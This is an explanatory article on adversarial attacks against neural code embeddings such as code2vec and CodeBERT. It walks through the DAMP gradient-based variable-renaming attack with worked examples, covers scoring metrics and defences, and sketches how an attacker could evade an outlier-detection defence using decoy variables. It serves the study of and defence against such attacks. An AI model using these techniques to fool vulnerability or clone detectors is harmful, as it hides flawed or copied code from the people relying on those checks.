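# Adversarial examples for neural program embeddings in program analysis

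## Program embeddings, adversarial examples and how attacks are scored

A neural program embedding is a vector, typically of several hundred numbers, that a neural network computes from a piece of code. The network, or the part of it that computes the vector, is called the encoder. Other software then uses the vector instead of the code for program analysis (the automatic examination of programs). Program analysis tasks include naming functions, finding bugs, classifying programs by what they do, detecting copied code and answering code searches.

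Compilers and type checkers analyse programs by fixed rules, whereas an encoder learns from examples, often millions of functions from public repositories. Its output can come to depend on features that don't affect what the code computes, such as the names a programmer chose. An adversarial example is a program deliberately edited to exploit this dependence, so that it runs exactly as before but the model's output changes from right to wrong.

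### From source text to numbers

The most direct encoders take code as a sequence of tokens (names, keywords, operators and brackets) in the order they appear in the file. Older search tools counted tokens but ignored their order. *Enhancing Code Understanding for Impact Analysis* (2026) traces the development from those tools through word2vec, a network that learns a vector for each word from the words around it, to current encoders.

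A parser can also turn the text into a syntax tree, which drops the punctuation and keeps the nesting of expressions and statements. code2vec, an early model and a frequent target of attacks, combines a collection of paths through this tree into one vector. *PassSum* (2026), which summarizes functions, still computes one vector per path. Individual paths miss the dependencies between variables, so *PassSum* relies on a later stage of the network to recover them.

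Graph encoders represent those dependencies explicitly by adding edges to the tree, such as a data-flow edge from each use of a variable to the place where the variable last received a value. A graph neural network then updates each node's vector from the vectors of its neighbours.

Since about 2020 most encoders have been pretrained transformers, networks that compute the vector of each token from all the tokens in the input. Pretraining usually means training the network to predict hidden tokens in a large body of code. CodeBERT is the standard example. GraphCodeBERT adds data flow to the input, and UniXcoder adds the syntax tree. According to *Enhancing Neural Code Representation with Additional Context* (2025), tokens work well for local meaning, trees for syntax, and graphs for relationships across the program, but none is best for everything.

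Many newer embedding models start from a decoder-only language model, which generates text token by token. *CoRoVA* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to fine-tune such a model contrastively, on pairs of items whose vectors should lie close together. Model sizes now vary widely. *Recall Before Rerank* (2026) compares 17 code retrieval models with between 125 million and 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

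### What happens to the vector

A common arrangement adds a classifier, a further network that takes the encoder's vector and gives a probability for each possible label. *Optimizing Code Embeddings and ML Classifiers for Python Source Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) keeps the encoder and classifier separate. Its pipeline runs Python code through CodeBERT and feeds the last layer's vectors, one per token, to a vulnerability classifier. The pipeline cuts off snippets that exceed CodeBERT's maximum input length, so the classifier never receives the rest. Other systems train the encoder and classifier together. In both arrangements, an attack succeeds when the edit moves the vector across the boundary between two labels.

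Clone detection and code search need no labels at the end, only a distance between two vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. An attacker who wants to hide a copy tries to push its vector away from the original's. An attacker who wants a file to come up in searches tries to pull its vector towards the queries.

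Some tasks require scores at each location in the program. A bug finder may blank out one use of a variable and score every variable in scope as a candidate for the gap, and a type predictor scores the possible types of each name. In these tasks, an edit can cause an error far from where it was made. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, changed the model's choice of variable in one method by renaming a variable in another.

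### Where small encoders remain in use

Large language models now dominate machine learning for code, and they can classify programs too. Small encoders are still used because they are cheap. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists among their uses removing duplicates from training corpora, retrieving and ranking code, and flagging near-duplicates in coding agents' workflows. It puts a typical encoder at about 125 million parameters and cites evidence that it can match or beat generative models of 7 to 15 billion parameters on clone detection and classification.

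Retrieval for agents uses slightly larger embedding models. *CodeNib* (2026) supplies coding agents with the relevant parts of a repository, and its evaluation includes embedding models with 0.6 and 1.5 billion parameters. An embedding error in such a pipeline can also affect the agent's large language model, because the retrieved code becomes part of its input.

Research on attacks focuses even more on small encoders. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers on whether a model's output stays the same after code is edited without changing its behaviour. CodeBERT appears in 15 of them, GraphCodeBERT in 12 and code2vec in 10. Decoder-only models appear in about 27% of the papers. Java is a test language in 33 papers, Python in 19 and JavaScript in five.

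### Loss, gradients and the trouble with nudging a program

During training, a loss function turns each of the model's answers into a number that measures how wrong it is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight in the network, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Training moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction:

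$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta_t, x, y).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the input, $y$ for the correct label, $J$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size.

Someone who holds the weights can run the same calculation on the input. The weights stay fixed, and the attacker changes $x$ so that the loss of the correct label goes up:

$$x' = x + \eta\,\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y).$$

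To get one particular wrong label $y_{bad}$, the attacker instead steps downhill on the loss of that label:

$$x' = x - \eta\,\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y_{bad}).$$

This works well on images. Changing a pixel's brightness from 120 to 121 still leaves a picture, and many thousands of changes too small to notice can together alter the predicted label.

Code does not allow such steps. Suppose the name `sum` is entry 4,107 in the model's vocabulary and `socket` is entry 4,108. No name lies between them, and their numbers don't indicate how similar they are. The encoder looks up a vector for `sum`, which an attacker could nudge, but the result will almost never be the vector of a real name. The nearest real name may lie in a quite different direction from the one the gradient gave, so Yefet and colleagues point out that moving to that name is not guaranteed to be a good step. The changed program must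 also parse, compile and behave as the original did. The gradient can still help choose which name to try next, and each try needs a new run of the model.

Code also has no equivalent of the invisible changes that can be made to images, because every edit to a program shows in its text. Researchers who want to keep the edited program close to the original therefore limit the number of edits. Yefet and colleagues allow one renamed variable or one added declaration.

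### Edits that leave behaviour alone

A semantics-preserving edit changes the text of a program and leaves what it computes unchanged. Take a Java function of five lines:

```java
int total(int[] prices) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int p : prices) sum += p;
    return sum;
}
```

Renaming `sum` to `socket` throughout gives a function that returns the same number for every array:

```java
int total(int[] prices) {
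    int socket = 0;
    for (int p : prices) socket += p;
    return socket;
}
```

So does adding a variable that nothing uses, which is a simple form of dead code:

```java
int total(int[] prices) {
    int socket = 0;
    int retries;
    for (int p : prices) socket += p;
    return socket;
}
```

A human reader would find the last version odd but would still see that it adds up prices. We have to measure whether an encoder gives the three versions similar vectors.

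Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, counted 94 such edits across 28 publications, 25 of which rename variables. The table gives the main classes, each with an example, a condition the example must meet, and the share of the 45 papers reviewed by Asgari and colleagues that use the class.

| Class of edit | Example | Condition | Share of papers |
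|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `sum` becomes `socket` | Every occurrence in scope changes, and no other variable there has the new name | 86.5% |
| Dead code | Add `if (false) { ... }` or an unused variable | The block never runs, or nothing uses its result | 64.5% |
| Control flow | A for-loop becomes a while-loop | The body contains no `continue` | 58% |
| Data | `a < b` becomes `b > a` | Evaluating `a` and `b` has no side effects | 50% |
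| Functions | Reorder a function's parameters | Every call changes to match | 24.5% |
| Library calls | `printf` becomes `cout` in C++ | The output comes out the same and in the same order | 6% |
| Comments | Add, move or delete a comment | None, as far as execution goes | 6% |

The conditions are easy to overlook. The usual recipe for turning a for-loop into a while-loop moves the initialisation in front of the loop and the increment to the end of the body. Here is a loop that adds up the non-negative numbers in an array:

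```java
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    sum += a[i];
}
```

The recipe produces this:

```java
int i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    sum += a[i];
    i++;
}
```

In the for-loop, `continue` skips the rest of the body, but the increment still happens. In the while-loop, `continue` skips the increment too, so `i` stops growing at the first negative number and the program hangs.

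He and colleagues give conditions for each of the six edits they use, and some are subtler than this one. Replacing `x++` with `x += 1` is safe only where nothing uses the value of the expression, because `x++` yields the old value and `x += 1` the new one. In Python, `x += e` and `x = x + e` agree for numbers but can differ for lists. The first changes the existing list, which affects any other variable that refers to it, while the second builds a new list. The Python parser gives no types, so their tool rewrites every such statement anyway. They call the edit a heuristic and expect few failures on the arithmetic-heavy competition programs they study, but they have not measured the failure rate.

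Published tools often fail such checks. Hort and colleagues took 39 edits from four shared code repositories, applied them to C and C++ functions from open-source projects and inspected up to 20 results per edit by hand. They found that 23 of the edits changed the behaviour of at least one function. One tool moved the definition of a loop variable `i` inside the first for-loop, which left `i` undefined in a later loop that also used it. Another missed variable names inside embedded assembly code.

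A single failure was enough to rule an edit out, so the 59% figure is not the share of edited programs that are broken. It also may not hold for the studies that the tools came from, which ran them on other data. Still, it makes unchecked results hard to interpret. If an edit changes what a program does, the model's new output may be correct for the new program, in which case the attack hasn't exposed an error. In vulnerability detection, an invalid edit could even remove the vulnerability.

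### What the attacker knows and wants

Suppose a model $f$ correctly labels a program $c$ as $y$, and let $\Delta(c)$ be the set of edited programs that the attacker may use. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for any $c'$ in $\Delta(c)$ with $f(c') \neq y$. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label $y_{bad}$ in advance and looks for a $c'$ in $\Delta(c)$ with $f(c') = y_{bad}$. Targeted attacks are harder because only one wrong label counts. When a detector has only two labels, vulnerable and safe, the two kinds of attack are the same.

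White-box attackers have the model's weights and can compute gradients. Black-box attackers can only submit programs and observe outputs. A confidence score helps them because it shows when a failed edit has still lowered the probability of the correct label, for example from 0.95 to 0.70, so they can build on that edit. If the model returns only a label, they can't tell most failed edits apart.

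A black-box attacker can also use a surrogate, a model that the attacker can inspect, in place of the real target. One way to get a surrogate is to query the target many times and train an imitation on its answers. The attacker then makes adversarial examples against the imitation and submits them to the target. This depends on whether the examples transfer, meaning that they also succeed on a model they were not made for, which varies a lot from case to case.

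Asgari and colleagues distinguish one-pass search methods, which apply edits at random or by a fixed rule without feedback, from gradient-based and evolutionary methods. An evolutionary attack keeps a population of edited programs, scores each one (for example, by how far the model's confidence has dropped), and then combines and mutates the best.

None of these attacks change the model. In *SoK*, a survey of security in AI for code, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish them from training-time threats such as data poisoning, in which the attacker plants examples in the training set. The most common defence, adversarial training, does act on training, by adding adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data.

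### Scoring an attack

Suppose a test set has 1,000 programs and the model classifies 800 of them correctly. An untargeted attack then makes it misclassify 600 of those 800. The attack skips the 200 programs that the model already misclassified.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 800 / 1,000 | 80% |
| Attack success rate | 600 / 800 | 75% |
| Robustness | 100% − 75% | 25% |
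| Accuracy under attack | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |
| Fall in accuracy | 80% − 20% | 60 points |

A paper's abstract can report the same experiment as 75%, 60 points or 20%. These figures differ mostly in their denominators, because the attack success rate counts only the programs that the model got right before the attack, while accuracy counts all of them.

Which model looks better can also depend on the score. Suppose a second model classifies 500 of the 1,000 programs correctly but misclassifies 300 of those under attack. Its accuracy under attack is also 20%, but its attack success rate is only 60%, so its robustness is 40% against the first model's 25%. Its accuracy falls by 30 points instead of 60. Yet it is much less accurate on ordinary code, at 50% against 80%. Clean accuracy should therefore always be reported for a defence that raises robustness, because the defence may have done so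 by reducing clean accuracy.

For a targeted attack, the numerator counts only the programs that end up with the chosen label. If 240 of the 800 programs do, the targeted success rate is 30%, even if the predictions for many of the other 560 changed to other wrong labels.

A robustness figure is meaningful only if the allowed edits and the search effort are stated. Yefet and colleagues stop after a fixed number of steps and count the attack as failed if it has found no suitable name, though one may still exist. In the example, if another hour of computing, or permission to rewrite loops as well as names, flips 80 of the 200 programs that survived, robustness drops from 25% to 15% with no change to the model. Measured robustness is therefore an upper limit, and a weak attack will give a high figure for any model.

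Many studies apply a fixed set of edits to the whole test set, without any search, and compare accuracy before and after. He and colleagues did this with CodeBERT on C++1400, a benchmark of C++ solutions to 1,400 programming problems, where the model has to identify the problem that each program solves. Accuracy fell from 89.63% to 39.92%. The attack success rate cannot be calculated from these two numbers, because the edits can also turn wrong answers right, which offsets some of the loss. We can conclude only that the edits turned between 55% and 67% of the originally correct answers wrong. An attacker who chose the worst edit for each program could presumably do more harm.

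Another score, the share of predictions that change, counts corrections and new errors alike. Hort and colleagues report that their 16 valid edits changed the output of two vulnerability detectors in 49% of cases. Both detectors were right 62% to 65% of the time on unedited code, so a fair number of those changes may have been corrections.

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Asgari and colleagues found more than 60 metric labels in the 45 papers they reviewed, and only 12 of those papers report an attack success rate in any form, under several names. Confidence intervals are rare. For tasks whose output is a list of words or a ranking, defining success also requires a threshold, because a summary can lose half its correct words, or a search result can drop from first place to ninth, without being simply wrong. Studies of such tasks usually report the fall in an average quality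 score, which cannot be converted into the share of programs successfully attacked.

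## Naming a method: code2vec and attacks by renaming

Programmers usually name a method after what it does, so public code contains millions of method bodies already labeled with a short description. Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018), in *code2vec*, used such methods to train a model that predicts a Java method's name from its body. A code review tool could use the model to suggest a better name when the programmer's choice doesn't fit. The authors also wanted the vector that represents a method to be useful for other tasks, and they chose naming as the test because it is hard. They argued that a vector good enough for predicting names should also be good enough for tasks such as detecting malware.

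One example in the code2vec paper is a method that copies an array of strings into a new array in reverse order. Given only the method's body, the model assigns a probability of 77% to the name `reverseArray`, although the word "reverse" does not appear in the code.

### From the syntax tree to a name

code2vec starts from the leaves of the syntax tree, which hold the names, literals and types in the code. Exactly one path connects any two leaves. It climbs from one leaf to the lowest node above both and then descends to the other leaf. A path together with the values at its two ends is a path-context. The statement `x = 7` gives this one:

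$$\langle\, x,\;\; \text{NameExpr} \uparrow \text{AssignExpr} \downarrow \text{IntegerLiteralExpr},\;\; 7 \,\rangle$$

Renaming `x` to `socket` changes the value at one end and leaves the path alone.

Longer paths can carry a lot of information. For example, suppose a method loops over a field called `elements` and returns `true` if it finds a match. One of its paths runs from `elements` up to the loop, then down through the `if` and the `return` to `true`. That path nearly describes the whole method, which the model correctly names `contains`.

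The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of leaves, so a method with 20 leaves has 190 pairs. Alon and colleagues leave out very long and very wide paths and sample at most 200 path-contexts per method during training. Raising the limit to 300 brought no improvement.

The model has one table with a learned vector for every leaf value and another with a learned vector for every path. For a path-context with values $s$ and $t$ at its ends and path $p$, it looks up the three vectors and joins them into one long vector:

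$$c_i = [\,e_s\,;\; u_p\,;\; e_t\,]$$

Next it multiplies this vector by a weight matrix $W$ and applies the function tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1:

$$\tilde{c}_i = \tanh(W c_i)$$

This step mixes the three parts, so that the same path can count for more or less depending on the names at its ends.

Most path-contexts say little about what a method does, so the model learns how much weight each one deserves. It computes the dot product of $\tilde{c}_i$ with a learned attention vector $a$ and turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

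$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(\tilde{c}_i^{\top} a)}{\sum_j \exp(\tilde{c}_j^{\top} a)}$$

In their conference slides, also titled *code2vec*, Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues give an example with three path-contexts that score 3.5, 2.8 and 1.7. Their weights come to about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The program embedding, which the authors call the code vector, is the weighted sum:

$$v = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \tilde{c}_i$$

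A third table holds a vector $t_y$ for every method name $y$ that the model can predict. The probability of a name depends on the dot product of its vector with the code vector:

$$q(y) = \frac{\exp(v^{\top} t_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(v^{\top} t_{y'})}$$

This last formula is a softmax, like the one for the attention weights. The model predicts the name with the highest probability, and it can only choose among names that occurred in the training data.

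The tables hold almost all of the model's parameters. According to the slides, they store 128 numbers for each of 1 million leaf values and 1 million paths, and 384 numbers for each of 300,000 method names. That comes to about 371 million parameters, while $W$ and $a$ together have fewer than 150,000. Each name is a single symbol with its own row, so the model starts with no information that `newArray` and `oldArray` have anything in common.

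### Training data and accuracy

Training minimises the negative-logarithm loss by adjusting $W$, $a$ and the three tables together. Alon and colleagues trained on 14,162,842 methods from 10,072 popular Java projects on GitHub and kept another 413,915 methods for testing. Training took about a day and a half on a single graphics card.

The code2vec evaluation compares the words in the predicted name with those in the correct name, ignoring their order. If the correct name is `countLines`, the prediction `linesCount` counts as fully correct. The prediction `countBlankLines` contains both correct words and one wrong word, so its recall is 100% and its precision 67%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 80%. Over the whole test set, code2vec reached an F1 of 58.4%. The best earlier method, which used the same kind of paths but no neural network, reached 49.9%. Much of the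 gain came from the attention weights. With equal weights for all path-contexts, F1 was 49.4%, and with all the weight on a single path-context it was 38.5%.

The score of 58.4 may somewhat overstate the model's performance. The authors shuffled files from all projects together before splitting them, so a test method can share a project, and its naming habits, with training methods. They also acknowledge that some duplicated code may remain. The result has also been hard to reproduce. *A Search-Based Testing Framework for Deep Neural Networks of Source Code Embedding* (2021) retrained code2vec and fell short of the published score, but it used different data because the original source files were missing.

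Alon and colleagues hid parts of every path-context from the trained model, which gives a rough measure of how much its performance depends on names. F1 was 40.6 with only the leaf values visible and 12.3 with only the paths visible. This comparison exaggerates the role of variable names, since leaf values also include types and literals, and the model had never trained on input with so much missing. But Alon and colleagues do list the dependence on variable names as a limitation. They had trained the model on well-kept projects with good names, and they warned that uninformative or adversarial names usually make its predictions worse.

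### Choosing a new name by gradient

Yefet and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on code2vec, exploited this limitation in a white-box attack called DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs). DAMP makes one edit, either renaming a variable or adding an unused one, and looks for the name that most harms the model's prediction.

The model finds a variable's vector by its row number in the table, and row numbers are no use to someone who wants a gradient, because the gradient with respect to a row number is zero almost everywhere. DAMP therefore represents the name as a one-hot vector $\bar{v}$. This vector has one entry for every name in the vocabulary, which is 1 for the current name and 0 for all others. If $E$ is the table of name vectors, then $E^{\top}\bar{v}$ is simply the row of the current name, so the model computes the same thing as before. Now, however, the loss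 has a gradient with respect to $\bar{v}$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the variable's embedding, added up over every place where the variable occurs. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_{\bar{v}} J = E\,g.$$

The entry for each candidate name is the dot product of its vector with $g$, and it estimates how the loss would change if the variable had that name. A single gradient computation therefore scores every name in the vocabulary.

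In a targeted attack, $J$ is the loss for the label the attacker wants, so the attacker looks for the lowest score. DAMP subtracts the gradient from the one-hot vector and picks the name with the largest entry in the result (the argmax).

Here is one step with made-up vectors of two numbers. The variable is called `array`, its vector is (0, 0), and the gradient there is (0.5, −1.0). There are three candidate names:

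| Candidate | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `index` | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| `result` | (0, 1) | −1.0 |
| `ttypes` | (−1, 1) | −0.5 − 1.0 = −1.5 |

The name `ttypes` has the lowest score, so DAMP tries it first.

Moving the embedding against the gradient and then choosing the nearest real name would have had a different outcome. A step of size 0.4 leads to (−0.2, 0.4), where the nearest name is still `array`, so the variable keeps its name. A step of size 0.8 leads to (−0.4, 0.8), where the nearest name is `result`, which has a worse score than `ttypes`.

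An untargeted attack instead uses the loss of the correct label and picks the name with the highest score. If the scores in the table came from that loss, the attack would pick `index`.

The scores are only estimates, because they assume the loss changes linearly between the current name's vector and the candidate's, when it actually curves. The estimate can be far off when the two vectors are far apart. DAMP therefore renames the variable, checks that the new name doesn't collide with another variable, and runs the model on the renamed program. If the model still doesn't predict the desired label, DAMP computes a new gradient at the new name and continues from there.

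The attack is a breadth-first search with two settings. The width is the number of top-scoring names that DAMP tries at each step, and the depth is the number of steps. For code2vec, Yefet and colleagues set both to 2. The search then tries two names and two more from each of those, for at most six names per variable, and takes a few seconds at most.

### A sorting method relabelled

The best-known example from the work on DAMP is a bubble sort. With its original parameter name, `array`, code2vec labels it `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. Here is its outline with the parameter renamed, and with comments in place of the loops and the swap:

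```java
void f(int[] ttypes) {
    // go through the array again and again until a pass makes no swap
        if (ttypes[j] > ttypes[j + 1]) {
            // exchange the two neighbours
        }
}
```

The model now labels the method `contains`, with a probability of 99.97%. Yefet and colleagues had picked that target arbitrarily. With the name `mstyleids` the label becomes `get`, and with `possiblematches` it becomes `indexOf`. In a separate attack, they kept all the existing names and added the unused declaration `int upperhexdigits;` at the end, which changed the label to `escape` with a probability of 100%.

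Some of these names, such as `possiblematches`, suggest the target label, while others look meaningless. A few work in more than one method. For example, adding `int introsorter = 0;` changes the predicted name to `sort` both for a method that reverses an array and for one that finds an index. However, Yefet and colleagues found that an adversarial name for one method generally doesn't transfer to another.

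One name can have a lot of influence because it appears in many path-contexts. In a method with 20 leaves, five of which are the same variable, that variable appears in 85 of the 190 pairs. Renaming it changes $\tilde{c}_i$ and the attention weight for each of those path-contexts. Because the weights add up to 1, any total weight these path-contexts gain comes from the ones that describe the rest of the method. The name of an added unused variable affects fewer path-contexts. Its declaration adds two leaves, a type and a name, which brings the total to 231 pairs, and the new name appears in 21 of them.

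### Success rates

Yefet and colleagues took their test methods from Java-large, a dataset of more than 16 million Java methods with separate projects for training and testing. They attacked only methods that code2vec had named correctly and excluded those with no parameters or local variables, since these have nothing to rename. The results are attack success rates in the usual sense, but only for these selected methods, so we can't calculate the model's accuracy under attack on all code from them.

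For comparison they used two simpler ways of finding names, with the same number of tries as DAMP. One picks names at random from the vocabulary. The other is a frequency baseline that looks for names that occur mostly in methods with a given label. Robustness to the untargeted attacks was as follows (lower means a stronger attack):

| Source of the new name | Renamed variable | Added unused variable |
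|---|---|---|
| DAMP | 6.0% | 21.8% |
| Random names | 34.1% | 54.9% |
| Frequency baseline | 53.5% | 84.0% |

DAMP changed the label of 94% of the methods. A handful of random names, chosen without a gradient or any knowledge of the model, still changed the label of about two thirds.

An untargeted attack on this task is easy, however, because code2vec chooses among roughly 200,000 names, many of them near-synonyms, and any change in the predicted name counts as a success. Even a change from `size` to `getSize` counts, although a programmer would hardly call the new name wrong. The paper doesn't report how many of the changes were harmless in this way.

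Targeted attacks don't have this problem, unless the target happens to be close in meaning to the original name. Yefet and colleagues drew ten target names at random from those that occur at least 10,000 times in the training set. The abstract of their paper mentions a success rate of up to 89%. That rate belongs to `mergeFrom`, by far the easiest of the ten:

| Target name | DAMP, renaming | Frequency baseline, renaming | DAMP, unused variable |
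|---|---|---|---|
| `mergeFrom` | 89.6% | 91.0% | 77.4% |
| `init` | 51.6% | 25.7% | 12.4% |
| `run` | 48.5% | 59.1% | 22.4% |
| `load` | 44.4% | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| `remove` | 36.9% | 15.2% | 20.0% |
| `add` | 31.4% | 13.3% | 6.3% |
| `value` | 23.3% | 28.2% | 1.7% |
| `size` | 21.7% | 22.1% | 4.0% |
| `isEmpty` | 21.0% | 1.9% | 12.4% |
| `clear` | 17.2% | 11.0% | 2.1% |
| Mean of the ten | 38.5% | 28.2% | 17.2% |

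For a typical target, one renaming succeeds in about a third of the methods. That is still a high rate for at most six tries per variable. Yefet and colleagues did not test rarer target names, so the rate may not apply to them.

The frequency baseline beats DAMP on four of the ten targets, including `mergeFrom`. It picks the name with the largest share of its occurrences under the target label, which requires the training data but neither weights nor gradients. Its success on `mergeFrom` suggests that some variable names occur almost only under that label, and that the model has learned to treat them as strong evidence for it. (`mergeFrom` is a standard method in code generated by Google's Protocol Buffers, which would explain such uniform names.) An attacker without access to the model could exploit this using only a large collection of public Java code. On `isEmpty`, however, the baseline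 almost always fails, while DAMP succeeds on one method in five.

Giving the variable the target's name rarely works. Calling a variable `size` made the model predict `size` in only 0.5% of the methods. Across all ten targets, this approach succeeded about 11% of the time, even with similar-vector names as a fallback.

DAMP had much less success against graph networks on a different task, which the next section takes up.

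### Defences: hiding names or training on bad ones

The simplest defence is to hide variable names. Yefet and colleagues replaced every variable name with the same "unknown" symbol, so that an attacker's choice of name makes no difference. They tried this both with the original model, hiding names only at test time, and with a model retrained without names.

Outlier detection hides at most one name per method. It compares each variable's vector with the average vector of all the other names and literals in the method, and finds the variable $z^*$ that lies farthest away:

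$$z^* = \arg\max_{z}\; \left\lVert \frac{1}{|S_z|}\sum_{s \in S_z} e_s \;-\; e_z \right\rVert_2$$

Here $z$ ranges over the method's variables, and $S_z$ contains all its names and literals except $z$. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the detector replaces that name with the unknown symbol before the code reaches the model. The authors set the threshold to 2.7 after trials on separate data. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also replaces more harmless names.

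In adversarial training, the model sees every training method twice, once as written and once with a name chosen by a single untargeted DAMP step, and has to give the correct label both times. This made training about three times slower. A faster variant, adversarial fine-tuning, trains the model normally and then makes one pass over only the adversarial versions. The last defense tried was a smaller vocabulary, on the theory that rare names have unreliable vectors because they appear too seldom in training.

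| Defence | F1 without attack | Robustness, untargeted renaming | Robustness, renaming towards `run` | Robustness, untargeted unused variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.0% | 51.5% | 22.8% |
| Hide names at test time | 80.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hide names and retrain | 90.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Outlier detection | 97.9 | 74.4% | 96.5% | 96.7% |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 68.8% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
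| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.1 | 13.6% | 68.9% | 31.1% |
| Vocabulary of 100,000 | 99.0 | 2.6% | 32.5% | 19.6% |
| Vocabulary of 10,000 | 92.7 | 6.6% | 45.8% | 31.1% |

(The paper gives two slightly different values, 21.8% and 22.8%, for the undefended model's robustness to unused variables.)

Yefet and colleagues measured the F1 scores in the table only on methods that the original, undefended model names correctly, so that model scores 100 by construction. A retrained model loses points wherever it disagrees with the original but gains none for methods that it names correctly and the original doesn't. The loss in F1 from retraining could well be smaller if measured on all methods.

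Retraining without names therefore seems better than it did at first. It lowers F1 by at most about 10 points on this set, and no choice of name can affect the model. The 100% robustness does not extend to other edits, such as rewriting a loop. It is also less obvious for added unused variables than for renaming, because a new declaration adds path-contexts to the method whatever the variable is called.

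Shrinking the vocabulary did not make the model more robust. With only the 100,000 most frequent names, it was slightly easier to attack than before, and with only 10,000 it was about as easy as before. Rare names with unreliable vectors therefore can't be the main reason for the weakness, since an attacker can do nearly as much damage with common names.

The authors judge outlier detection and adversarial training to be the best compromises. Across the ten targets, these defenses lower the mean success rate of DAMP's renaming attack from 38.5% to 9.7% and 7.2%, respectively, but their effect varies widely by target. Outlier detection blocks almost every attempt to make the model predict `mergeFrom`, but only reduces the success rate for `load` from 44.4% to 39.7%. Adversarial training reduces the rate for `load` to 11.7%, but only lowers it from 17.2% to 14.9% for `clear`.

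### An attacker who knows about the detector

Yefet and colleagues assumed that the attacker has access to the model but not to the defence in front of it. For outlier detection, this is a strong assumption. The detector is one formula applied to name vectors the attacker already has. The only secret is the threshold, which an attacker could estimate by trial and error.

Suppose the detector protects the model in the example with the three candidate names, the other names and literals in the method have an average vector of (0.2, 0.3), and the threshold is 1.0. The name `ttypes`, at (−1, 1), is about 1.39 from that average, so the detector hides it and the attack fails. The name `result`, at (0, 1), is only 0.73 away. An attacker who knows about the detector would discard `ttypes` before the search and try `result`, whose score of −1.0 may well be good enough for the attack to succeed.

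The results for `load` suggest that this would often work. DAMP was not optimized to avoid the detector, yet the detector stopped hardly any of its successful attacks, so plenty of names must lead to `load` without standing out. For `mergeFrom`, nearly all the successful names stood out, so an informed attacker might find few replacements.

The detector is also weak because it hides only the most distant variable. An attacker allowed two edits could rename one variable to `ttypes` and add an unused variable with an even stranger name as a decoy. The detector would then hide the decoy and leave `ttypes` visible.

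These experiments included neither attack, so how far robustness would fall is unknown. It would not rise, since an informed attacker can always use the original attack. The 74.4% in the table is therefore an upper limit on robustness against attackers who know about the detector, and possibly a very loose one. Adversarial training doesn't rely on secrecy in this way, because the defence is part of the weights that a white-box attacker works with, but its 68.8% comes from only a short search. Hiding all names is the only one of these defences where knowing about the defence doesn't help an attacker who can only rename variables.

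As a simpler defense, a tool could delete unused local variables before the model receives the code. Compilers and code editors already routinely warn about them. Yefet and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that no program can detect unreachable code in every case, so an attacker could hide an unused variable better.

### Whether the vectors help with other tasks

Alon and colleagues hoped that their vectors would be useful well beyond naming methods. Kang, Bissyandé and Lo (2019), in *Assessing the Generalizability of code2vec Token Embeddings*, tested this on three tasks. They used the vectors of individual names from code2vec's input table, not the code vector of a whole method. For comparison, they trained GloVe on similar Java code. GloVe is a language-processing technique that derives word vectors from how often words occur near each other.

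The first task was to write a one-sentence comment for a method. The researchers used code2vec's vectors as starting values for a translation network and trained it on more than 330,000 methods. They scored the comments with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human-written text on a scale from 0 to 100. The network did better with code2vec's vectors than with random starting values in two of four set-ups, and worse in the other two. Its best score was 33.5 with random values and 31.0 with code2vec's vectors.

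The second task was to identify the author of a program, using nine programs from each of 250 participants in a programming contest. A network that started from code2vec's vectors was right 39% of the time. It reached 50% with GloVe vectors and 69% with random starting values. A simpler network that used weighted counts of words and short word sequences reached 77%.

For the third task, clone detection, Kang and colleagues modified SourcererCC, a tool that counts the tokens two pieces of code have in common. Their version averages the code2vec name vectors of each piece and compares the averages by cosine similarity. On student programs in which about 1% of all pairs were clones, it found 45% of the clones, against 1% for the original tool. But only 3% of the pairs it reported were real clones, against 87% for the original, which is too few for practical use. It also did worse on clones that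 differ only in names or literal values, finding 81% of them against 93% for the original.

Kang and colleagues concluded that code2vec's vectors don't carry over readily to other tasks. Their results are weaker evidence about code2vec as a whole, because averaging name vectors discards the paths and attention weights that distinguish it from simpler methods. They also admit that their way of adding the vectors to existing tools may have been naive, and they found no explanation for the poor results.

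In *Embedding Java Classes with code2vec*, Compton, Frank and colleagues (2020) combined the code vectors of whole methods into a vector for a class. They retrained code2vec on code with all variable names obfuscated, to force the model to rely on structure. They report that, on a new collection of classification problems, the resulting vectors reflected what the code does more accurately than the ordinary model's vectors, and that variable names no longer affected them. In the experiments of Yefet and colleagues, hiding variable names had made the prediction of method names less accurate. On these other tasks, it apparently made the vectors both more robust and more useful, which suggests that the original model's reliance on names was partly specific to the task of naming methods.

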